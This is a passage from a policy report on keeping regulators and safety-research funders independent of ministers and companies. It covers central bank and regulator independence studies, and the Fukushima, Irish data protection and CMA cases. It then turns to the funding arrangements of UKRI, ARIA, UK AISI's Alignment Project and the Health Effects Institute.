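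The result for industrial countries came almost entirely from the limits on lending to the government. Rules on the governor's appointment, term and dismissal did not contribute significantly. One possible reason is that a lending limit forbids something specific, so outsiders can easily tell when a government has broken it.

The turnover result may also reflect high inflation getting governors fired. Cukierman and colleagues tested for this and found that high turnover in one decade predicted inflation in the next, and that inflation also predicted turnover. They still believed that part of the effect ran from turnover to inflation. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2007) were more sceptical. In *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?*, they used data on governors in 137 countries and found that a governor was more likely to lose the job when inflation was high, when there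 was an election, and when the political system was unstable. Once they accounted for the effect of inflation on turnover, turnover no longer predicted inflation.

Doubts have also grown about the legal measure. VoxEU's *Central bank independence and transparency* describes a new analysis, using both the 1992 data and a newer index, that found a weak or non-existent link between independence and inflation.

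Turnover also misses pressure that works without a dismissal. *Populism and central bank independence*, by Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan, covers about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018. When populist rhetoric in a country increased, its central bank's legal independence tended to fall, but governors were no more likely to lose their jobs early. The researchers suggest that firing a governor alarms investors, and that a government may not need to fire one if public attacks already produce the policy it wants.

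### Putting a friend in the job

More recent studies look at why governments choose a particular governor. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) examines 317 appointments in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. It rates each new governor's independence using the person's past ties to the government, press coverage at the time, and survey responses from 262 academic economists.

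Laws protecting central bank independence became much stronger over those decades, but appointments did not become more independent. Where central banks gained the power to set monetary policy themselves, reforms meant to protect governors from politicians were associated with more political appointments. Ioannidou and colleagues call this a "seesaw effect", in which politicians who lose one route to influence use another if the politics stay the same. The effect was weaker in countries under outside scrutiny, such as those trying to join the EU or borrowing from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

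*The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (2026), an IMF working paper by Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, reaches a similar result with different data. They read news reports about 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies since 2000 and judged 38% of the changes politically motivated. The share was 13% in advanced economies and 48% in emerging markets, and it was almost unrelated to the strength of the central bank's legal independence.

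Bolhuis and colleagues also tried to deal with reverse causation. They compared countries before and after the announcement that a central bank governor would be replaced for political reasons with similar countries that had no such change, allowing for earlier economic trends. Short-term interest rates fell after the announcement, and growth and inflation rose. This is better evidence than a simple comparison between countries, but a government that replaces its governor for political reasons may also be planning other changes. The researchers tested whether expectations of looser government budgets explained the results and found that they did not.

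### Regulators on paper and in practice

Regulators are harder to study because they have no common outcome like inflation. In *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, Gilardi (2005) adapted the central bank index to 106 regulators in 17 Western European countries. The index weights five things equally: the status of the head, the status of the board, relations with government and parliament, control over money and organisation, and regulatory powers. The highest score was 0.83 out of 1. About a fifth of the regulators scored 0 because a ministry did the work itself. The British and American AI institutes would score close to 0.

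Gilardi mainly asked why governments protect some regulators more than others. Energy and telecoms regulators scored about twice as high on independence as those for food, medicines and the environment. Reassuring investors matters most where they can't move what they have built, such as a power grid, and matters less for safety regulators. Governments also gave regulators more independence where the government risked losing office to rivals, and where there were fewer "veto players", meaning parties or institutions that can block a change.

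*De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) compared formal with actual independence at 16 regulators. It measured actual independence by signs such as staff movement and party appointments, and rated independence from politicians separately from independence from firms. This measure is much closer to what people mean by independence than a count of agency heads who leave, but it takes so much work that the sample was small.

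Maggetti found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's was less independent in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti fitted a line to the 16 cases, which predicted that a body with full formal independence would score 0.37 higher on actual independence, on a scale from 0 to 1, than a body with none. The standard error was 0.43, so the true effect could be large, zero or negative, and 16 cases are too few to show that the law doesn't matter.

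Hanretty and Koop gave up some of that detail to study 87 agencies and 321 chief executives. They measured actual independence by turnover, as the central bank researchers had, and by political vulnerability, meaning how often an agency gets a new head within six months of a new government taking office. More formal independence predicted more actual independence once they accounted for the rule of law and the number of veto players in each country. Without those adjustments, the correlation between the two was only 0.03.

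Gilardi's findings may explain part of this change. Countries with few veto players give their regulators more legal protection, but their governments can also interfere more easily because few actors can block them. A simple comparison can therefore hide any benefit of the legal protection.

The effect was still modest. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence raised actual independence by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A similar increase in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and Britain, had about twice the effect. The effect of formal independence became less certain when Hanretty and Koop counted departures within nine or twelve months of a new government instead of six.

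Both of their measures can mislead. Britain has had two changes of prime minister since it founded UK AISI, and a new director, Henry de Zoete, arrived within weeks of the second. That would give the institute a vulnerability score of 50%, against an average of 9% for the 87 agencies. But de Zoete replaced an interim director, so the timing may mean little. The measures can also make a head seem independent who kept the job for years by never upsetting a minister. Hanretty and Koop looked at the few heads who had lasted at least 12 years and found little sign that they had been obedient.

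Reverse causation could bias the results for regulators in either direction. A government that already intends to leave a regulator alone loses little by guaranteeing its independence in law, which makes the law look more effective than it is. Another government may strengthen the law only after a scandal, so that strong laws appear alongside bad records and look ineffective. Hanretty and Koop's data can't separate these possibilities because they mostly average each agency's behaviour over its whole life. The ideal study would follow the same agencies before and after a change in the law.

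Agencies may become more or less independent over time. Maggetti found that older agencies tended to be more independent of politicians, perhaps because they had built up experience and a reputation. Thatcher found in *Regulation after delegation* that European regulators were well protected from party politics, though the evidence on their relations with business was more mixed. But in *National de-delegation in multi-level settings*, Rangoni and Thatcher (2022) describe national politicians politicising such agencies after giving them significant powers.

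Independence doesn't guarantee good decisions either. LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015) reports that the formal independence of competition authorities had no significant effect on foreign investment or inflation. Many other things affect both, so they are only indirect measures of an authority's work. Gilardi and Maggetti give a more direct example, Britain's former Financial Services Authority. It had more than 2,500 staff and was independent on paper and in practice, yet critics blamed its light-touch approach for failing to prevent the financial crisis.

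Few of the regulators in these studies faced an industry as concentrated as frontier AI. Japan's nuclear regulator, Ireland's data protection authority and Britain's competition authority have all dealt with a few very powerful companies.

### Japan: a regulator inside the ministry for nuclear power

Before 2011, ten regional companies supplied most of Japan's electricity, and nine of them ran nuclear plants. The largest, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency regulated nuclear plants but belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials could move between the agency and the rest of the ministry in an ordinary career.

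The main safeguard was a separate Nuclear Safety Commission, whose job was to double-check the agency's work. The government could also point to a 2007 review by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The reviewers judged the agency effectively independent of the ministry's energy branch, though they suggested making this clearer in law.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up its own inquiry, which interviewed more than 1,000 people and reported in July 2012. It called the accident "man-made" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

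The inquiry found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could knock out all power at the plant. The agency knew TEPCO had not dealt with the danger but never specifically instructed it to. Regulators had also asked the power companies to write a justification for not preparing for a long blackout. TEPCO resisted new rules partly because they might interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. It knew far more about its plants than the regulators did, and the inquiry concluded that the company had in effect come to control its supervisors.

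The ministry, the agency and the companies all wanted the plants to keep running, so no minister had to order anyone to be lenient. The second body was a weak check because it was just as reluctant to challenge the industry. A second AI tester would add little protection if it relied on the same companies for information and shared the first tester's aims.

Japan replaced both bodies in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners for five-year terms, with the consent of both houses of parliament, and can dismiss them only for reasons set out in law. The authority is attached to the environment ministry, which cannot direct its decisions. Staff are in principle barred from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power, and the commissioners hold most of their meetings in public.

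In November 2024 the new authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because there might be an active fault beneath it. This was its first such refusal under the new rules. Because the decision deprived a power company of a reactor, it is much stronger evidence of independence than the wording of the statute.

Politicians have found less direct ways to influence the authority, such as choosing its commissioners. Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist who had taken a hard line on earthquake risks, left in 2014 when his first term ended. One of the new commissioners was a nuclear engineer who had received money from the industry. The government defended the choice by citing the engineer's expertise.

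In 2023 parliament moved the limit on how long reactors may operate out of the nuclear safety law and into a law that the economy ministry administers. The authority's commissioners had voted four to one to accept the change, with the dissenter arguing that it did nothing for safety. The majority argued that a reactor's useful life is a question of energy policy, and that the authority would still inspect ageing reactors and could shut down unsafe ones. This division of work is reasonable, but it also shows how a government can reduce a regulator's remit without interfering with the people who run it.

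### Ireland: strong legal protection and a small country

Ireland's Data Protection Commission must meet the EU's standard of complete independence, which is stricter than any that applies to an AI testing institute. It leads oversight of Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies across the EU because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Technology companies are among the country's most important employers, and a few American multinationals pay a large share of its corporation tax.

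The commission has used its power to fine large companies. The Irish Examiner's *Commission facing Big Tech's 'very well-resourced legal teams' in data protection cases* reports that Des Hogan, one of its commissioners, told a parliamentary committee that it had imposed more than €4 billion in fines. The companies were appealing in all but two of the cases against large platforms, and firms rarely appeal so often against a regulator that does what they want. Mondaq's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* says the commission imposed another €530.77 million in 2025, almost all of it on TikTok.

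Critics reply that much of this toughness came from outside Ireland. In May 2023 the commission fined Meta a record €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The German news article *Plötzlich Facebook-Lobbyistin* reports that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems had sued the commission three times and spent ten years in court to get that decision. Even then, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, had to order the commission to impose a fine. The commission had wanted to stop the transfers without a fine, which it argued would be disproportionate.

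Helen Dixon, who led the commission until February 2024, later joined a law firm that had represented Meta in court against it. She said she wanted to look at the questions from different angles. In 2025 the government appointed Niamh Sweeney, a former Meta lobbyist, as a commissioner, and a group of privacy experts and campaigners from across Europe wrote to object. Hogan rejected the criticism, saying that candidates go through an independent, high-level selection process. He added that if such backgrounds ruled people out, "we wouldn't have anyone applying for jobs in this country."

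Hogan has a point about a small country with a large technology industry, and AI testing has an even smaller pool of experts. But a fair selection process mainly shows that a candidate is qualified. It can't remove the doubt when that person has to judge a former employer. The TikTok fine doesn't resolve that doubt, because it came before Sweeney's appointment and concerned a different company.

A person's past job is also a poor predictor of loyalty. The Irish Times' *Former Twitter executive to become State's next online safety commissioner* reported in November 2026 that Sinéad McSweeney would fill the post. She had taken Twitter to the High Court and settled the case in 2022.

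No minister is known to have ordered the Irish commission to drop a case, so in that sense its legal independence held. But the appointment process did not stop a former lobbyist from joining the commission, and legal protection did not make it quick to punish Meta. The most effective safeguard in the Meta case was a European body that could overrule the commission and did not depend on Ireland's economy.

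### Britain: a chair who had to move on

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can block mergers and impose rules on the largest technology companies. It is a non-ministerial department, and the business secretary can legally remove its chair only on limited grounds, such as incapacity or misbehaviour. Separate panels of independent members decide the most serious merger cases, so the chair can't simply dictate the result.

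In 2023 the CMA blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, and Microsoft publicly attacked the decision as bad for Britain. The CMA later approved a revised deal. The Labour government elected in 2024 wanted faster growth and asked regulators for ideas for achieving it. In January 2025 ministers pushed out the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, well before the end of his term. His interim replacement was Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business.

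Bokkerink formally stepped down as chair of the CMA, so ministers didn't have to show that he had done anything wrong. Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, said he had recognised it was time to make way for somebody who shared the government's mission and strategic direction. The government defended the change by saying that it sets the overall direction while the CMA still decides individual cases. Ministers have a democratic right to set economic policy, and a chair who obstructed it would be a problem, but they could have published new priorities for the CMA without replacing the chair, and they did publish some later that year.

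Hanretty and Koop describe a precedent from 2000, when an earlier Labour government decided not to reappoint the head of the Office of Fair Trading, one of the CMA's predecessors, after a whispering campaign against him. They found that decisions not to reappoint were by far the most common kind of political departure among the agencies they studied.

The CMA continued its work on large technology companies after the change of chair. Two days later, it opened investigations into Apple's and Google's mobile platforms, and in October 2025 it gave both companies a special legal status that allows it to impose rules on them. Gurr's appointment didn't stop an independent panel from recommending in July 2025 that the CMA consider the same treatment for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, a recommendation Amazon disliked.

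However, the change in January gave the public more reason to doubt the CMA's lenient decisions. In March 2025 the CMA found that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for an investigation under the merger rules, and campaigners suspected political pressure. The decision may have been legally correct, and nothing published shows that ministers influenced it.

The panels may not last. In early 2026 the government consulted on replacing them with committees of the CMA's board, arguing that this would make decisions faster and more consistent. The change would also move the hardest cases closer to people ministers appoint, just after the panels had proved their value as a safeguard.

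### What carries over to AI bodies

UK AISI has almost no formal independence, so it could gain more from a new statute than most established regulators could. Hanretty and Koop's results suggest that going from zero to the average level of legal protection would increase actual independence by roughly half a standard deviation or a little more. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but the estimate comes from older regulators in Western Europe and may not hold for a young body with very different work.

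The clearest lesson from the research on central banks and the events in Japan, Ireland and Britain is that protection against dismissal needs to come with limits on appointment. If an AI law gave the director a secure seven-year term but let one minister choose any candidate, it could protect that minister's ally for seven years. An independent panel could draw up the shortlist, parliament could approve the choice, and the law could rule out a second term.

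It also helps to have somebody else who can act when the body or its head doesn't. The European board could order the Irish commission to fine Meta, and the CMA's panels could reach their own conclusions whatever the new chair thought. The international network of AI institutes can't do this because it has no power over its members. It could still help them share results, and Maggetti found that the regulators most active in European networks tended to be more independent of the companies they oversaw. An institute abroad that had tested the same model would at least know if another institute's critical findings had disappeared.

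The result for lending limits suggests that specific duties may work better than general promises of independence. For example, a deadline for publishing test results is easier to enforce than a duty to act independently. The comparison between lending limits and publication deadlines is loose, but outsiders could notice a breach of either without knowing what the minister had said in private.

Other parts of the evidence from central banks apply poorly to AI testers. A central bank has a numerical target, and investors judge a new governor within days. Ioannidou and colleagues found that government bonds gained value when a country announced a more independent governor. No market prices the independence of an AI tester, so a government that appoints a weak director will not immediately face higher borrowing costs.

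The regulators in Japan, Ireland and Britain could also force companies to cooperate. A nuclear plant can't operate without a licence, and Meta can't legally ignore the Irish commission. The British and American AI institutes mostly depend on companies choosing to share their models. A company that dislikes an independent tester could stop cooperating without lobbying anyone, and it might be more willing to do so if the tester no longer had the prime minister's personal support. A law separating the British institute from ministers could therefore leave it more dependent on the companies, unless the law also gave it a right of access to their models.

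## How can public money for safety research be kept free of ministers and companies?

A body that funds research depends less on AI companies than one that tests models, because it can award grants without access to a model. But whoever provides its money may care what the researchers study. A minister who wants investment might prefer research on making AI reliable enough to sell over research on whether companies should slow down. A company might rather pay for work on making models follow instructions than for a study of how often its own safeguards fail.

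Funders rarely need to suppress results to influence research. Nobody knows at the start what a three-year project will find, so a funder with strong preferences does better to influence which topics and people get funded. This is also harder to detect than suppression, because a project that was never funded leaves no missing results for anyone to notice.

### The Haldane principle

Britain has traditionally limited ministers' control over research funding through the Haldane principle. Ministers decide how much public money goes to research and set the broad priorities, while experts choose the individual projects. The principle is named after Richard Haldane, a politician who led a 1918 review of how government was organised, though the modern rule took shape decades later.

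The UK Parliament wrote a version of the Haldane principle into the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017*. The Act created UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, which contains seven research councils. The minister responsible can attach conditions to UKRI's money, earmark some of it for a particular council, and give UKRI binding directions on spending. When using these powers for the councils, the minister must "have regard to" the Haldane principle. As the Act defines it, the principle is that decisions on individual proposals "are best taken following an evaluation of the quality and likely impact" of the research, for example by peer review.

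That wording is fairly weak, because a minister who must "have regard to" a principle has to consider it properly but can then depart from it. The definition also requires an evaluation before the decision but leaves open who makes it, so a minister could read the experts' scores and then choose.

The Act gives stronger protection to the general funding that universities receive through Research England, another part of UKRI. Ministers may not tie conditions on that money to particular research programmes or to the hiring of academics. The research councils, which would normally receive a proposal for an AI safety project, have no such protection. Ministers must publish how much they give UKRI and how much of it they earmark for each council, but the section on directions does not require them to publish the directions they give.

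Ministers can also apply pressure without using these powers. In autumn 2023 Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, wrote to UKRI demanding that it close an equality committee because of what some members had posted about Israel and Gaza. Wonkhe's *Can the Secretary of State tell UKRI what to do* points out that the letter was not a formal direction under the Act. UKRI still suspended the committee while it investigated. The investigation cleared the members, and in 2024 Donelan withdrew an accusation against one of them and the ministry paid that member £15,000 in damages.

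Academics disagreed about how much harm a determined minister could do. In Inside Higher Ed's *Dispute over "woke science" risks damage to U.K. science* (2023), John Womersley, a former head of one of the councils, warned that Donelan could delay or even cancel the national assessment that determines how universities share £2 billion a year. Kieron Flanagan, a professor of science policy, thought a cancellation highly unlikely. A private request might have worked better than the public attack, which the historian Glen O'Hara thought had backfired because UKRI would now find it harder to soften its policies without seeming to give in.

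#### Fewer and larger programmes

Ministers have since used their legitimate power over priorities more actively. According to Rathbone (2026), in *What is happening with UKRI funding and the STFC cuts?*, UKRI will receive £38.6 billion over four years and has divided its work into curiosity-driven research, government priorities and support for innovative companies. Its chief executive, Ian Chapman, wrote in February 2026 that the government had given "clear direction" to do fewer things better. Times Higher Education's *More 'tough decisions' on science spending to come* reports that UKRI will run one programme instead of several in fields such as AI, where several councils have an interest.

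This is compatible with the Haldane principle, because ministers are entitled to choose priorities. But the principle gives less protection when programmes are few and large. If the government asks for one big project on AI reliability and only two universities could run it, choosing the priority comes close to choosing the project. Also, when the research councils were separate, researchers with an unfashionable idea could apply to more than one.

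UKRI is also changing how it judges proposals. From October 2026 its programme directors may choose whichever assessment method suits each call, and UKRI will test letting its own staff reject weak applications at the start, according to Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI*. UKRI has sensible reasons for this, since some calls attract very large numbers of applications and AI can now help to write them. But a ministry can influence staff more easily than a changing group of outside reviewers, so UKRI should at least record why staff rejected each proposal.

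The statutory principle doesn't cover UK AISI's grants, because it applies to money that a minister gives to UKRI and the institute is part of the government. Experts assess applications for its grants because the institute has chosen to work that way, and a minister could change the procedure without going to Parliament.

### ARIA: more freedom and less scrutiny

The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* created ARIA, which funds ambitious research with a high chance of failure. ARIA was modelled on the American military agency whose work led to the internet, and the government committed £800 million to it.

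The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a separate legal body with its own property. Ministers can give it directions only on national security grounds. They can't dissolve it until February 2032, ten years after its founding Act passed, and then only if both Houses of Parliament agree. The chair appoints the executives, and a minister may block an appointment only for reasons of national security, according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022). The minister chose the first chief executive, but the same rule applies to later ones.

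The explanatory notes also show a large gap in ARIA's independence. A minister appoints the chair and most of the other non-executive members, and may remove them for long absence, for unfitness, or on "such other grounds as the Secretary of State considers appropriate". So although a minister can't remove the chief executive, they can replace the chair, who will appoint the next one. The minister also decides the size of ARIA's grant and its conditions. Ministers can give ARIA orders only on grounds of national security, but that is also the most likely reason they would want to interfere with research on frontier AI.

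ARIA's main contribution to AI safety is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that David Dalrymple designed and led as programme director. If a power company wanted an AI system to balance its electricity grid, for example, engineers would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what must never happen, such as an overload on a particular line. The AI would then have to supply a proof, which a separate program could check, that its plan keeps the risk below an agreed limit. The company would need to trust the proof checker and the model, but not the AI.

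The approach had a low chance of success when ARIA announced it, because nobody knew whether engineers could model complicated real situations well enough for such proofs to mean much. A conventional panel might have rejected it for that reason. ARIA gives its programme directors a lot of freedom to fund risky work, which protects research from cautious experts as well as from ministers. The drawback is that one director's judgement, and perhaps their personal friendships and grudges, can heavily influence funding decisions.

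Outsiders also have a harder time checking for this at ARIA. Parliament exempted the agency from the Freedom of Information Act and the usual public procurement rules so that it could move quickly with a small staff. It must publish accounts and an annual report. It can accept gifts, which could in principle come from an AI company. A safety funder with the same freedom would need stricter rules than ARIA's on disclosing gifts and interests.

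### Political approval of American grants

American policy has moved the other way. On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025). It requires every federal agency head to name a senior political appointee to review calls for proposals and discretionary grants, and to check that they fit the agency's priorities and the national interest. The American Association of Immunologists' *President Trump Issues Sweeping Executive Order Giving Political Appointees Oversight* (2025) notes that the appointees must use their independent judgement.

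Under Trump's order on research grants, agencies may still ask scientists to review proposals, but political appointees must treat the reviews as advice and may not routinely defer to them. A British minister who followed the Haldane principle would do roughly the opposite. Scientific American's *Trump Order Gives Political Appointees Vast Powers over Research Grants* describes political control that would extend from the first call for proposals to the final review. That control would continue while the research is under way, because the order also tells agencies to write their grants so that they can end any that no longer serve their priorities.

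The democratic case for letting appointees approve individual grants resembles Roberts's argument in *Slaughter*, because voters can remove a president but not a panel of professors. Peer reviewers also have weaknesses, including a tendency to favour familiar ideas. But a government can change the direction of research by publishing new priorities, which everyone can read and criticise. When appointees approve individual grants, they can also reject a particular university or researcher, and outsiders will struggle to tell a political rejection from a scientific one.

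The National Science Foundation (NSF) matters most here because it funds a large part of American university research in computer science. In 2023 it ran a $20 million programme on the safety of machine learning systems, partly funded by the philanthropic organisation Open Philanthropy. The order's effect on the NSF is difficult to measure because the administration was already using the kind of control that the order extended. In the spring of 2025, months before Trump signed the order, the NSF had cancelled more than 1,000 grants, saying they no longer matched its priorities. Any later fall in NSF grants could therefore have several causes.

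The White House's feud with Anthropic makes the danger to AI safety research easy to imagine. An appointee could reject a good proposal because the applicant used to work at Anthropic, or because the results might embarrass a company the president likes. No public evidence shows that this has happened to an AI safety grant, but the applicant would probably never find out.

### Canada's outside administrator

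Canada puts some distance between ministers and grants by having CIFAR, a research charity, run the grants for outside academics. These grants are one of two research streams at the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government launched in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. In the other, government scientists at the National Research Council work on questions the government chooses.

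A minister who wanted to stop one of those academic projects would have to pressure a separate organisation with its own board and a reputation to protect. Researchers may also trust CIFAR more than a ministry. The arrangement needs no new law, so almost any government could copy it quickly.

The arrangement is easy to undo for the same reason. CIFAR manages other large federal programmes, including Canada's national AI research strategy, so it has a lot to lose by annoying the government. A charity can also take donations from companies. Using one as an administrator protects research from both ministers and companies only if its agreement with the government gives it the final decision on grants and it publishes the names of its donors.

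### The Alignment Project

UK AISI's largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, mixes public money with money from the companies whose models the institute tests. It funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend (alignment) and on controlling systems that don't. The project began in July 2025 with £15 million. New contributors had brought the total to £27 million by February 2026, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

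The public backers include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, CIFAR, UKRI and ARIA. The philanthropic backers include Schmidt Sciences and Renaissance Philanthropy. Several investment funds are also backers, as are the technology companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business), but not Google.

In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced a grant of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), which Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer. That is around a fifth of the £27 million fund. AWS provides computing power and, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, so does Anthropic. UK AISI's February announcement gives a sum only for OpenAI, and doesn't specify whether Microsoft is contributing cash, computing power or something else. It also doesn't divide the £27 million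 into cash and credits, so outsiders can't work out how much of the fund comes from industry.

A company has little control over cash it has already paid into a fund, but it can withdraw computing credits. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* also offers researchers API credits, according to its website, which pay for using a company's models over the internet. A company that supplies these credits can normally see how people use its models and can suspend an account, so a team studying a model's flaws might depend on the model's maker for every experiment.

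There is a good case for accepting the money. The institute could fund only 60 of the more than 800 applications it received from 42 countries. At the average grant of about £450,000, OpenAI's contribution pays for roughly 12 projects that the fund might otherwise have rejected. The companies' computing power also helps university researchers, who can seldom afford enough of their own.

The institute also runs smaller programmes for which it lists no company as a contributor. UK AISI's *Grants* describes the Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and non-profits, and the Systemic Safety Grants, which have gone to 20 projects on risks to systems such as hospitals and financial markets. Government money alone can therefore pay for safety grants, though mostly smaller ones.

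OpenAI's grant is awkward because the institute also tests OpenAI's models. The grant is worth nearly a tenth of the institute's annual budget. It goes to outside researchers and doesn't pay the testers' salaries, so a threat to withdraw it would be much weaker than a threat to withhold a model. The institute's leaders may still want OpenAI to give again, which gives them one more reason to stay on good terms with the company.

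#### Advisers with other roles

Seven outside experts guide the fund's direction and research focus, according to a list UK AISI published. One of them, Zico Kolter, is listed as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He also sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer reported when the fund began. Another adviser, marked "TBC" on the list, is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind.

Yoshua Bengio, a third adviser, founded LawZero, a non-profit that received one of the first 60 grants. Nothing published suggests that he took part in that decision, and LawZero's project, an AI system designed to be safe from the start, fits the fund's purpose well. He has also been scientific director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI. A fund that excluded everyone connected to a company or an applicant would lose many of its best advisers.

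Such connections are manageable if people declare them and withdraw from the decisions they affect. However, neither of the fund's two main public documents for applicants, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and *How to apply*, contains a conflict-of-interest rule for advisers, reviewers or funders. The institute may well have internal rules. Publishing them, with a list of who withdrew from which decisions, would take almost no effort.

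### One grant from call to report

Suppose a university team wants £450,000 to study whether commercial AI models behave better when they can tell they are being tested. The results could embarrass OpenAI or Anthropic, which both support the fund, or the institute itself, if models could easily recognise its tests. The table follows this invented project through the fund's published process.

| Stage | What happens | How a funder could steer it | Protection in the published documents |
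|---|---|---|---|
| Call | UK AISI publishes its research priorities | Leave the subject out, or pay only for other subjects | Anyone can read the priorities |
| Background checks | The institute and its partners check the applicant | Remove an unwelcome team | A list of eligibility conditions, but no appeal |
| Outline | The team describes its project in about 500 words | Favour work that suits industry's needs | Five published criteria |
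| Full proposal | A "Research Sponsor" helps the team for four weeks | Suggest less awkward experiments | The final panel is independent of the sponsor |
| Decision | The panel assesses the proposal, and each funder may also score it | Give it a low score | Set criteria for the panel; funders may use their own |
| Contract | The team signs a funding agreement | Add limits on publication | A standard agreement for government money; other funders may set other terms |
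| Research | The fund pays monthly in arrears after progress reports | Dispute a milestone, or withdraw computing credits | Milestones agreed in advance |
| Results | The Alignment Project team reviews the final report | Ask for changes, or refuse the next grant | A check against the agreed outcomes |

The decision stage is the riskiest. The panel has fixed criteria, but OpenAI or Anthropic could judge the same proposal by criteria that applicants never see. The guidance doesn't explain how the fund combines the scores. If a company's low score only sends that company's own money elsewhere, the team could still receive a government grant and little harm is done. If the fund averages all the scores, a company could help block a study of its own models.

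OpenAI said that its money did not influence selection and only paid for more projects that had already passed review. The dates of the first round support this, since applications closed in September 2025 and decisions were due in November, three months before OpenAI's grant became public. Anthropic and AWS had backed the fund from the start, and the rule about funders' own criteria applied to them throughout.

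Expert help during the four weeks with a Research Sponsor probably benefits most applicants, particularly newcomers to AI safety. But a well-meaning sponsor who finds an experiment politically awkward could suggest a safer one, and the applicant has every reason to agree. Keeping the sponsor off the panel doesn't prevent this, because the panel only sees the proposal after the changes. If the institute kept the original outline with the final version, an auditor could compare the two across many grants.

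Monthly payment in arrears protects taxpayers from waste, but a small non-profit must cover its costs while it waits. If the funder disputed a milestone, such a team could be in serious difficulty within a couple of months. The institute can pay one instalment in advance in exceptional cases. Doing so routinely for small organisations would reduce this risk.

The guidance only briefly covers the end of the process, which matters most to the public. Applicants have to explain how they will share their findings, and the Alignment Project team reviews the final report to see whether the work met its goals. The guidance doesn't promise that researchers may publish without a funder's approval. The government's standard agreement may include that promise, but other funders can issue different terms. The simplest improvement would be one publication clause for every grant, whoever pays for it, with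 a short fixed period for removing details that would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system.

The fund's future is also uncertain. In February 2026 the institute promised a second round that summer. By August it had stated on its website, without giving a reason, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A funder that needs new contributions for each round has to keep its contributors happy between rounds. Two older research funders have tried to solve this problem.

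### The Health Effects Institute

In the late 1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed to know how exhaust fumes affected health, but American car makers didn't trust the agency's science, and hardly anyone trusted research by the car makers. In 1980 the EPA and the companies set up the Health Effects Institute, a non-profit, and agreed to split its core costs equally. Its first chair was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had ordered fired.

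Neither side controls the board. One committee of scientists chooses the studies and follows their progress. When a study ends, a second committee that had no part in choosing it reviews the results and writes a commentary. The institute publishes the commentary with the researchers' report, whether or not the findings suit the sponsors. It doesn't recommend policies, which makes it easier for both sides to accept its conclusions.

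People who chose and supervised an expensive study have a stake in its success and may be slow to admit that it went wrong. The separate review committee addresses this problem, which ordinary peer review does not. At the Alignment Project, the team that runs the programme also reviews the final reports.

The best evidence for the Health Effects Institute's independence comes from findings that each sponsor had reason to dislike. In the 1990s two large American studies linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths, and the EPA relied on them for strict new limits. Industry groups attacked the studies and demanded the underlying data, which included confidential health records. The institute had an independent team reanalyse the data, and in 2000 it published the results, which broadly confirmed the original findings. In 1999 an expert panel at the institute had made the regulators' work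 harder by concluding that the available studies of railway workers were too weak to be used to estimate the size of the lung cancer risk from diesel exhaust.

Two cases can't prove that the sponsors never influenced which questions the institute asked. The sponsors have a say in its long-term research plans, and either side could stop paying. Splitting the funding equally helps, because both sides wanted evidence that their opponents would have to accept, and a study that looked biased towards one sponsor would be worthless for persuading the other.

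A similar institute for AI safety could take half its money from governments and half from frontier companies, and give neither a vote on grants. This would work only if the companies wanted credible answers, and it is not clear that they do. Car makers faced an agency that would regulate exhaust fumes with or without good science, so better science was in their interest. AI companies in most countries don't yet face a regulator like that. An AI institute would also have fewer companies to draw on than the Health Effects Institute, where many vehicle and engine makers share the industry's half of the costs, so the departure of a single company could leave a large hole in its budget.

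### From donations to a levy on gambling

The funding of British gambling research shows what can go wrong when companies choose how much to give. Until 2025, gambling companies had to contribute to research, prevention and treatment as a condition of their licences, but there was no minimum, and some gave as little as £1. Much of the money went through GambleAware, a charity that commissioned research and treatment and depended on these donations.

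Some researchers refused the money because it came from the industry they studied, and others took it and faced doubts about their work. NHS England announced in 2022 that it would stop accepting industry money for its gambling clinics, partly because patients were uncomfortable with its source. The total also depended on how much a few large companies chose to give, which made long studies hard to plan.

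In 2005 Parliament gave ministers the power to impose a levy on gambling companies, but the levy didn't begin until April 2025. Each company pays a percentage of its gross gambling yield, which is roughly what customers stake minus what they win back.

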